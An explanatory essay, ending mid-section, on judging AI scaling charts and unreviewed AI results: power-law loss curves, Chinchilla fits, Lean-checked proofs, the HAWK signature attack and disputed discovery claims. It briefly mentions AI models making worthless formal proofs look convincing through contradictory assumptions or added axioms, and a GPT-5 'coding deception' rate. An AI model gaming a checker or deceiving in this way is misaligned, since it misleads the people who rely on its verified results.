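# How Far to Trust AI Scaling Charts Shown to Investors and Results Without Peer Review

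## What scaling charts are and why investors see them

A scaling chart plots how well artificial intelligence models perform against their size, the computing power or money used to develop them, or sometimes just the date. The charts nearly always show performance improving as these inputs grow, and investors, journalists and governments read them as evidence about whether the next, larger model will be worth its cost. Most of the charts come from the companies that built the models, and most have never gone through peer review, in which independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Readers therefore have to decide how much such a chart should change their minds.

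### Loss, compute and the fitted curve

The modern charts go back to January 2020, when researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports the results of training language models that ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training text came from web pages and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

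The vertical axis shows the loss, which is the average error of a model's predictions of text. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Researchers average this over text that they kept out of the training, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 6 to about 0.25%. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among twenty equally likely tokens.

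Compute, on the horizontal axis, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (or, in other contexts, to run it). Kaplan and colleagues estimated training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text: two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. One pass of their largest model through their largest dataset would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took around a hundred thousand times as many.

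"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss follows a power law in compute, so multiplying the compute by a given factor lowers the loss by a fixed proportion, wherever on the curve one starts. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the curves for model size and amount of data were similar. Design choices such as the network's depth or width made little difference within a wide range.

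Their formula let the loss fall all the way to zero, although they knew that it could not, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody who reads "she was born in" can be sure of the town. Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a floor, and in that form the law reads

L = E + A/C^a

where L is the loss, C is compute, and A and a are positive constants that researchers obtain by fitting the curve to their results. E is the irreducible loss, the floor below which no model can go. The remainder, A/C^a, is the reducible loss, and it is the only part that more compute can shrink. The floor belongs to the text and not to the model: *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the next token remains for someone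 who knows everything that came before. For pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues could estimate the floor, and their billion-parameter models had almost reached it. For language, even the largest models of the time gave them no meaningful estimate.

Published versions usually have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. There is a good mathematical reason for this. Subtract the floor and take logarithms of both sides, and the formula becomes

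log(L − E) = log A − a log C

which is a straight line with slope −a. A chart that plots the whole loss instead will bend as it nears the floor. Kaplan and colleagues plotted the whole loss and saw no bend, from which they inferred that their models were still far above it.

Scaling laws are less dependable than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model, since different experimental conditions produce different slopes. The 2020 paper acknowledged that it had no solid theoretical understanding of the curves, and that without one it was difficult to tell when to trust them. It also calculated that if a developer followed its recipe far enough, the compute curve would predict a lower loss than the data curve allowed, so at least one of them had to fail by then. The paper put that point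 at roughly 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-4 used about twenty times that amount.

### What ten times the compute buys

With an exponent a of 0.05, close to the 0.050 in the 2020 paper, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times the compute, which is about a million times as much. The table shows a hypothetical model with a loss floor of 1.5 and a starting reducible loss of 1.0.

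| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

If the first model cost $100 million to train and the price per operation stayed the same, the second would cost $1 billion and the third $10 billion. The first extra $900 million would lower the loss by 0.11 and the next $9 billion by slightly less, but the two steps look the same on logarithmic axes.

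The total loss in the table falls by only a fifth over the millionfold increase in compute, because the floor stays the same. The 2020 exponent came from a formula for total loss that had no floor. Fitting the same data with a floor would have given a larger exponent for the reducible part, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not forecast any real model. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 instead of 0.050 for training runs that used a fixed batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments). With that exponent, halving takes about 190,000 times the compute instead of about a million.

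In his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reads the same numbers off the original chart. The loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 in the chart's units. Ord concludes that the curves are proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Both qualities matter to investors, but predictability has probably attracted more investment than poor scaling has deterred.

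### Why the formula matters to someone financing a data centre

People who finance a data centre pay for computing power long before there is a model to sell, and the formula offers a way to estimate what their money will produce. A budget buys a certain number of chips for a certain number of months, which determines how many operations can go into training, and the formula predicts the model's loss from that number. A laboratory can train a series of cheap models, fit the curve to their results, and state how much better an expensive model should be before anyone has paid for it. Without the curve, it can only say that a bigger model will probably be better. The 2020 paper also recommended making the model about five times larger and processing about twice as much text for every tenfold increase in compute.

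That last step, from small runs to a large one, extends the fitted curve beyond its data. This is called extrapolation, and it is where the risk in the calculation lies. It also predicts only the model's loss, which customers don't pay for. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a falling loss would lead to better performance on language tasks that people care about.

Low returns per unit of compute do not show that investing is a mistake, though. The Forethought essay notes that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of the one before, a very poor return by the standards of computer science. It then explains why well-informed people still invested. In 2020 the largest training runs cost a tiny fraction of what a big company could afford, so there was plenty of room to scale up. Revenue also need not change in proportion to loss. A model that is slightly better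 at prediction may be good enough to take over a job that its predecessor could not do at all, so revenue can climb steeply while the loss falls slowly. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on customers, and a loss curve contains no data on them.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), compared the company's computing capacity with its annualised revenue: 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute". This relation is far more attractive than the one from 2020, in which ten times the compute reduced the model's loss by about a tenth. In Friar's figures, ten times the compute goes with ten times the revenue, at a steady $10 billion or so per gigawatt.

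But Friar measures "compute" differently, as the gigawatts of electrical power behind all of OpenAI's capacity, including the machines that answer customers' questions, rather than as the operations in a training run. Three yearly totals would also line up like this if revenue were paying for the compute, and Friar says each influences the other. *OpenAI CFO defends spending*, a report on the technology news site Neowin, read the post as an attempt to reassure current and prospective investors. In a later post, *The work now within reach*, Friar proposed a stricter test for each investment, which is whether "the returns justify the capital committed".

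### The documents in which the charts appear

A chart is investor-facing if the company made it for people deciding whether to invest, or could foresee that they would use it. The clearest example is a chart in a pitch deck, a set of slides for prospective investors. Companies show these decks privately, and outsiders mostly learn about them from the press. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI's compute figure for investors had grown by $256 billion between February and July, while the company's projection of the cash it would burn had improved to $278 billion. A compute figure like this shows how much compute a company plans to buy, which corresponds to the horizontal axis of a scaling chart. Investors still need a reason to expect results from that compute, and a scaling curve may provide one.

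Launch posts, which announce a new model on the company's website, reach far more people. OpenAI's post for its o1 model in September 2024 had two plots of accuracy on problems from a hard mathematics competition for school students, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used while the model worked on its answers. Only the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so a straight line would mean that each doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points, which cannot continue past 100%. The same shape appears in technical reports, the long documents in which companies describe how they built a model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) advertises "log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and describes a process for choosing model designs by how they scale.

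Prospectuses carry more legal weight. A company must give investors a prospectus when it sells shares to the public, and in the United States it forms part of a filing called Form S-1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on its opening pages that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not ruled on its accuracy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2020 paper. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

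Executives also publish charts in essays, and readers may use a chart for something other than its stated purpose. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). His stated aim was to give AI developers a common measure on which to base shared safety standards, and he acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The same day, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, was still yielding gains. Two days later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the chart to judge the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham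 (2026) calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The chart's horizontal axis shows dates. A steeper line could come from more compute, better methods or better data, and the plot alone doesn't show which. Pachocki's purpose didn't require that distinction, but an investor could take the same chart as a sign that the spending is paying off. The chart doesn't show what another $100 billion would buy.

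### How a finding reaches the public

In fields that rely on journals, such as medicine, a research group typically submits a paper on its experiment to a journal, whose editors send it to independent specialists. These reviewers may reject it or ask for changes, and the process often takes months. Press coverage tends to follow publication. Many groups now also post preprints, which are papers put online before peer review or without any plan to seek it.

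AI papers usually appear first as preprints, and often get most of their readers before any reviewer has reported. The field's main venues are conferences, which review papers, but companies often publish only a technical report or a launch post. The 2020 scaling paper reached its readers as a preprint. OpenAI published its November 2026 loss figures on its own website, and analysts were drawing conclusions from them within hours.

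Peer review is only one kind of check, and reviewers seldom redo the work they read. Reproduction means repeating an analysis on the original data, or on data recovered from the original figures. For a scaling chart, this means fitting the curve again to the published points, which a competent outsider can do in an afternoon if the points are available. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or a new experiment. For a scaling chart, this means training a new series of models, which only a few companies can afford at the largest scales. When proof-checking software has verified every step of a mathematical proof, the theorem is proved and needs none of these checks.

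New training runs in 2022 changed the advice drawn from the 2020 scaling curves. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained their own models and arrived at a different split, now known as the Chinchilla law. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the newer recipe reaches the same loss with 1.75 to 4 times less compute, with larger savings for larger models. Anyone who used the original charts to budget a large training run between 2020 and 2022 was therefore planning to buy up to four times as much computing power as the result required.

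## Sorting a claim by what could prove it wrong

DeepMind could correct the 2020 scaling advice because it had the chips to train its own models. Most people who see a scaling chart don't have those chips. So before judging whether a claim is true, it helps to ask what an outsider would need to show that it is false. An outsider can test some AI claims in an afternoon with a laptop, but can test others only if the company that made the claim cooperates.

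The table lists claims from easiest to hardest to check, based on how quickly an error would be found. The order doesn't show how likely a claim is to be wrong. A forecast may turn out right, and a company's internal figures may be completely accurate.

| Kind of claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The proof files, the checking software and enough memory | Whether the theorem in the files is the one in the announcement |
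| Attack or result that anyone can run | The code, or the answer itself | How the company obtained it, and whether it extends to harder cases |
| Score by a released model | Access to the model and the test | Whether the test resembles useful work |
| Score by an unreleased model | The company's permission | Whether customers will get the same model |
| Internal measurement | The company's models, data and records | Which other measurements the company made |
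| Forecast | Time | Whether the method will work again |

A single announcement often contains claims from several rows, and the easily checked ones can lend the others more credit than they have earned.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are far too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software, most often a program called Lean. A person or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Papers for human readers skip obvious steps, but Lean needs every step, "no matter how trivial" (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). A small core program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under the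 permitted rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether its author is a famous professor, a stranger or a language model with a history of making things up. Ordinarily, mathematicians don't have time to verify every result their work depends on, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which formal proofs remove.

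AI made such proofs much faster to write in 2026. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 working years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI agents had written in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for the project, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

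The following month the company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The computer-checked version took 24 days. It exposed many small slips in the published arguments and 34 more serious problems. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) reports that the theorem, a key step in the classification, was true although its published proof was wrong. Specialists had relied on that literature for years, so in this case computer checking was stricter than human refereeing.

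The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the same as the one in the press release, so a person who can read both has to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so this version is false.

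That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a flawless proof establishes nothing. Rute (2025), advising users on the Lean community's chat forum, listed contradictory assumptions among the ways an AI model could make a worthless proof look believable, though he said such tricks had been rare. He also told readers to look for added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. In his view, each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

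Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In this case the proof is some evidence that the statement is correct, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove. Xena's author considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly.

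Investors are more likely to meet a simpler gap, where the theorem that was checked is not the one advertised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, proves a corollary from the paper instead of the conjecture. "Comes with Lean code" and "proved in Lean" are different claims, and someone who knows Lean can usually tell which one applies by reading the code's headline statement.

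Running the check may also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for anything until the code had compiled, which it did after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Proof checkers such as Lean can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that Lean accepted because of a flaw in its kernel. The developers say they released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report, in an account that skybrian quotes on a discussion site in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), a separately written checker called nanoda did not share the flaw, but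 Kumar had also shown how one file could exploit it and a different bug in nanoda at the same time. Several independent kernels now exist, and to pass more than one, an invalid proof would have to exploit a different flaw in each. The disproof was a deliberate attempt to break Lean. Its success is a reason to run a second checker on important results, but not to doubt the theorems that AI models proved in 2026.

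### Results that anyone can run

Some results need no proof assistant because readers can test them directly. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. The conjecture was that if a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map must reverse the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, wrote on X that "the jacobian conjecture is false" and gave a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

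The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture was a formula in a social media post, but it was better evidence than most journal articles because anyone could check it by doing the calculation. Others had verified it by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean, and dated their work to the day of the announcement.

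The attack on HAWK later that month is a more commercial example. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way for a computer to prove that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for schemes that would withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the schemes that advanced after an 18-month evaluation ending in May.

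HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the dimension of the problem an attacker has to solve. They had not found a symmetry of this kind that threatened HAWK, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model did. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had supplied as a target for attackers, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

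Anthropic released code that lets others check that result. It takes about three hours and 42 minutes to run on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. The code reconstructs a working signing key from a public key, signs a message with it, and passes the signature to NIST's reference software for HAWK. If that software accepts the signature, the attack has worked. Sceptics can generate a key that Anthropic has never seen and try the code on it.

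Anthropic published the attack on July 28. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells services in this field, reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result on NIST's public mailing list within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement. The designers had had time to check the attack, because Anthropic gave it to them in June. They had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in it, but they confirmed it and said that the straightforward repairs would make HAWK uncompetitive.

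The code covers only the small version. For the two versions meant for real use, Anthropic calculated that the number of operations needed for an attack had fallen from 2^150 to 2^108 for one and from 2^288 to 2^182 for the other, which are both still far beyond any computer. Running the code also doesn't confirm how the attack was developed. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours at a cost of around $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in lattices. Outsiders couldn't repeat that because the company had not released the model. The time and cost figures are more useful to an investor than the attack itself, because they bear on what the company might be able to sell, but they are also harder to check.

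On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and the company put the speed-up at 200 to 800 times. Nobody can run the attack, because the target would have to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so Anthropic could test only the components and calculate the rest. Mythos Preview found the method in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the speed-up as an "on-paper analysis" that may or may not survive once someone works out all the details. The AES result may well be right, but a reader in July 2026 had much stronger grounds for believing the HAWK result, even though both came from the same company and model.

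### Claims about who found something first

A correct result can be described falsely. On October 12, 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339 on a website of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His post was accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, an OpenAI mathematician, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, next announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

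Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" there meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers admitted their mistake and that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

The solutions were sound, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the error. The mistake was calling the problems "unsolved", which a reader could check by searching the literature or sending Bloom one email. The correction came quickly because the claim named specific problems on a public list. If Weil had written only that GPT-5 was now solving open problems in mathematics, Bloom would have had no specific problems to check.

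The episode is a poor guide to what the models can do. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved by February 2026. Most of that work was still literature search, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. The Jacobian counterexample followed five months later.

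In biology, it can be harder to settle who found something first. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users'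 transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

The claims in this announcement need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with the sequences can look for the enzymes in the databases. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was still unknown in early October. An outsider would need Anthropic's instructions to the agents and the logs of the search to learn how far the agents worked on their own. The claim about autonomy again matters most to someone valuing the company, and Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence for it.

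### When the company keeps the evidence

Anyone who pays for access to a released model can give it the same test that the company used, and outside testers routinely do. Researchers at several universities and Anthropic built one such test, CryptanalysisBench, from 191 code-breaking tasks so that others could measure the same ability. Outsiders can't check an unreleased model's score until the model is released, and the version customers get may differ from the one that took the test.

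Readers could check even less of the most consequential claim of late 2026. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, yet the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

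Between the two announcements, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels and would not identify the algorithms either.

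There are good reasons to believe the weaknesses exist. Two competitors found them independently, and a government agency with its own cryptographers called them valid. Both companies also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, which is expensive. But outsiders still can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The HAWK result included exact figures for how much work an attack took before and after. For these weaknesses, the public doesn't know which systems are affected or how much easier they have become to break. An investor can treat the discovery as real, but has no basis for putting a price on it.

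Withholding the methods does not count against the claim, because these algorithms protect live systems. Publishing working code for HAWK put no one at risk, since HAWK was only a candidate. The same kind of finding can therefore be among the easiest claims to check or among the hardest, depending on what the company can safely release.

### Where the usual scaling chart belongs

Peer review would have added almost nothing to the Jacobian counterexample or the HAWK attack, because any competent reader could run a test stricter than a referee's reading. The lack of review matters more for the AES speed-up, because specialists have to follow a long argument to check it. It matters even more for an internal measurement, because a referee may be the only outsider who can ask how the company took the measurement and what else it tried.

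The points on a typical scaling chart are internal measurements of models the company trained, often on data it has not released, and the curve beyond those points is a forecast. If the company publishes the numbers behind the points, outsiders can at least refit the curve. If it also releases the models, they can measure the loss on text they choose themselves. Few charts shown to investors come with the numbers or the models.

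The 2020 scaling curves were easier to challenge than many later ones because Kaplan and colleagues described their experiments, so another laboratory could run comparable ones. Outsiders have no described experiment to repeat for OpenAI's internal loss chart from November 2026.

Even waiting may not settle a forecast. Anyone can check a prediction about next year's revenue or a public test once the results are out. But if the prediction is about a future model's loss on a company's private text, only the company will know whether it came true, and it can choose whether to publish the result.

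## Checking the axes and the fitted curve

An investor can examine a company's scaling chart without access to its models. Reading the axes, counting the points and finding where the measurements end takes a few minutes. Checking the fitted curve takes longer, but outsiders have done it using only a figure in a published paper, and they found mistakes in one of the best-known scaling laws.

### What the axes measure

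The vertical axis is the first thing to check, because "performance" can refer to several measures that behave differently. Loss falls towards a floor, while accuracy on a test rises towards 100% and may start well above zero, since guessing earns about 25% when each question has four choices. Losses from two laboratories are comparable only if both models predicted the same text and divided it into tokens in the same way. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so some researchers report loss per byte of text instead of per token.

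The horizontal axis may show training compute, the compute a model uses to answer, the number of parameters, money or dates, as in OpenAI's loss chart of November 2026. Any of these axes should have numbers. The two o1 charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, from 2024, had no numbers on their compute axes, only the words "log scale", so a reader could not tell how much compute any point stood for. The vertical axes showed "pass@1 accuracy", the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt.

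Suppose accuracy on such a chart rises in a straight line from 20% to 80%. If the axis covers a hundredfold increase in compute, each gain of ten percentage points multiplies the compute required by about 2.2. If it covers a ten-thousandfold increase, each gain multiplies it by about 4.6. The two charts look identical, but if 60% accuracy costs $1 million in computing, 80% costs about $4.6 million in the first case and about $22 million in the second. OpenAI's charts supported its caption that o1 "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute, but readers could not use them to estimate the price of the next improvement.

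It also matters which axis has the log scale. When the vertical axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that the output multiplies by the same factor with each equal step to the right. Charts of exponential progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, often have this form, and people have learned to be impressed by them. The o1 charts had the logarithmic axis at the bottom, where a straight line is a sign of diminishing returns. Forethought's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* reports that many people's excitement about o1 came from misreading these charts. Redrawing the chart with ordinary spacing along the bottom helps prevent this mistake, because the straight line becomes a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

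The first check on a bar chart is whether each bar's height matches its number. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a slide on "coding deception", for which lower scores are better. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises* that GPT-5 scored 50% and the older o3 model 47.4%, yet o3 had a much taller bar. Futurism's *Off the Charts* describes another chart on which GPT-5's score of 52.8 looked better than its predecessor's higher score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the slides a "mega chart screwup", and the company corrected them in its blog post.

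The corrected post put GPT-5's deception rate at 16.5%, as Somatirtha also reported. The short bar on the deception slide fits that figure, so the mistake was probably in the label. Viewers caught the errors because the numbers didn't match the bars. They couldn't check the dots on the o1 charts this way because the compute axis had no numbers.

### What the points represent

The next step is to count the points and separate those the company measured from those it projected. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 research papers on scaling. Many did not give the number of points behind each curve. Those that did used between four and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Most of the papers covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than the models that investors pay for.

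The length of the extrapolation is the compute at the right-hand end of the curve divided by the compute of the largest trained model. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how long it can safely be. A curve that passes close to its points is weak evidence if the company fitted it to all of them, but much stronger evidence if the company left out the largest models, which researchers call held-out runs, and they still landed on the curve.

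Error bars are the next thing to look for, because two training runs of the same design end with slightly different losses. Each run begins from random values and usually processes the text in a random order. A number called the seed controls this randomness, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much a point could vary by chance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats repeated seeds and runs held out from the fit as the main tests of a fitted curve.

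The error band around a forecast should widen towards the right, because an error in the exponent matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. Suppose a company estimates the exponent at 0.050 but could be wrong by 0.005. Its forecast of the reducible loss could then be off by about 1.2% after a tenfold extrapolation, 3.5% after a thousandfold one and 7% after a millionfold one. Uncertainty about the floor adds to these errors. If a projection has no band, or a band of constant width, the company has probably left out this growing uncertainty.

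Finally, a reader needs to know what stayed the same from one point to the next. A line through a company's successive products doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the later models usually had better methods and data too. Even in a proper scaling experiment, the choice of runs can determine the result. When Li and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models trained on 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio for large budgets came out below 18. When they used only models with 22 or more, it came out above 22.

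Many researchers train all their models at one ratio of training text to model size, such as 20 tokens per parameter. Model size and training text then grow together, so researchers can't tell from the results how much each contributed. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fit ill-conditioned, which means that small changes in the measurements can produce large changes in the fitted constants. The curve may still work for a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it is a poor guide for a company that plans to change the ratio.

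Companies rarely put these details on a slide, and researchers often leave them out of papers too. Of the 51 papers in the 2025 survey, 45 gave a numerical scaling law, but only 28 described how the curve was fitted, 19 provided the analysis code, and 17 provided the measurements or saved models.

Judging by eye whether a plot shows a dependable trend is no substitute for these checks, because such judgments can vary widely. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* (Robertson, 2025) examined this variation using 46 plots of test performance that Lourie, Hu and Cho had sorted by eye. They had classed 18 of the plots, or 39%, as showing predictable scaling. Robertson gave the same plots to OpenAI's o3 model with three different sets of instructions. With the strictest set, o3 classed 3 plots as predictable. With the other two, it classed between 23 and 30 as predictable, and one of those sets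 gave 24 on its first run and 30 on its second.

The disagreement was mostly about untidy plots. No run chose any of the 13 plots that the original researchers classed as trendless or as getting worse with scale. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people, because Robertson's judges were runs of an AI model. It is better evidence that "predictable" needs a numerical threshold, which the original paper did not give.

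### How outsiders checked the Chinchilla law

The Chinchilla law has had unusually close scrutiny, partly because developers used it to plan very large models, including Google's Gemini. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and training text in three ways, and for one of these they fitted a single formula to the results:

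L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is again the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The fit gives the values of E, A, B, α and β.

Training compute C is about 6ND, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point moving a little compute either way gains nothing. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a best model size that grows in proportion to C^a, where

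a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and the model and the text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Equal growth was the main conclusion of the paper, which passed peer review, and the two methods that did not use the formula supported it. But the formula gave a value of 0.454 for a, with a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455.

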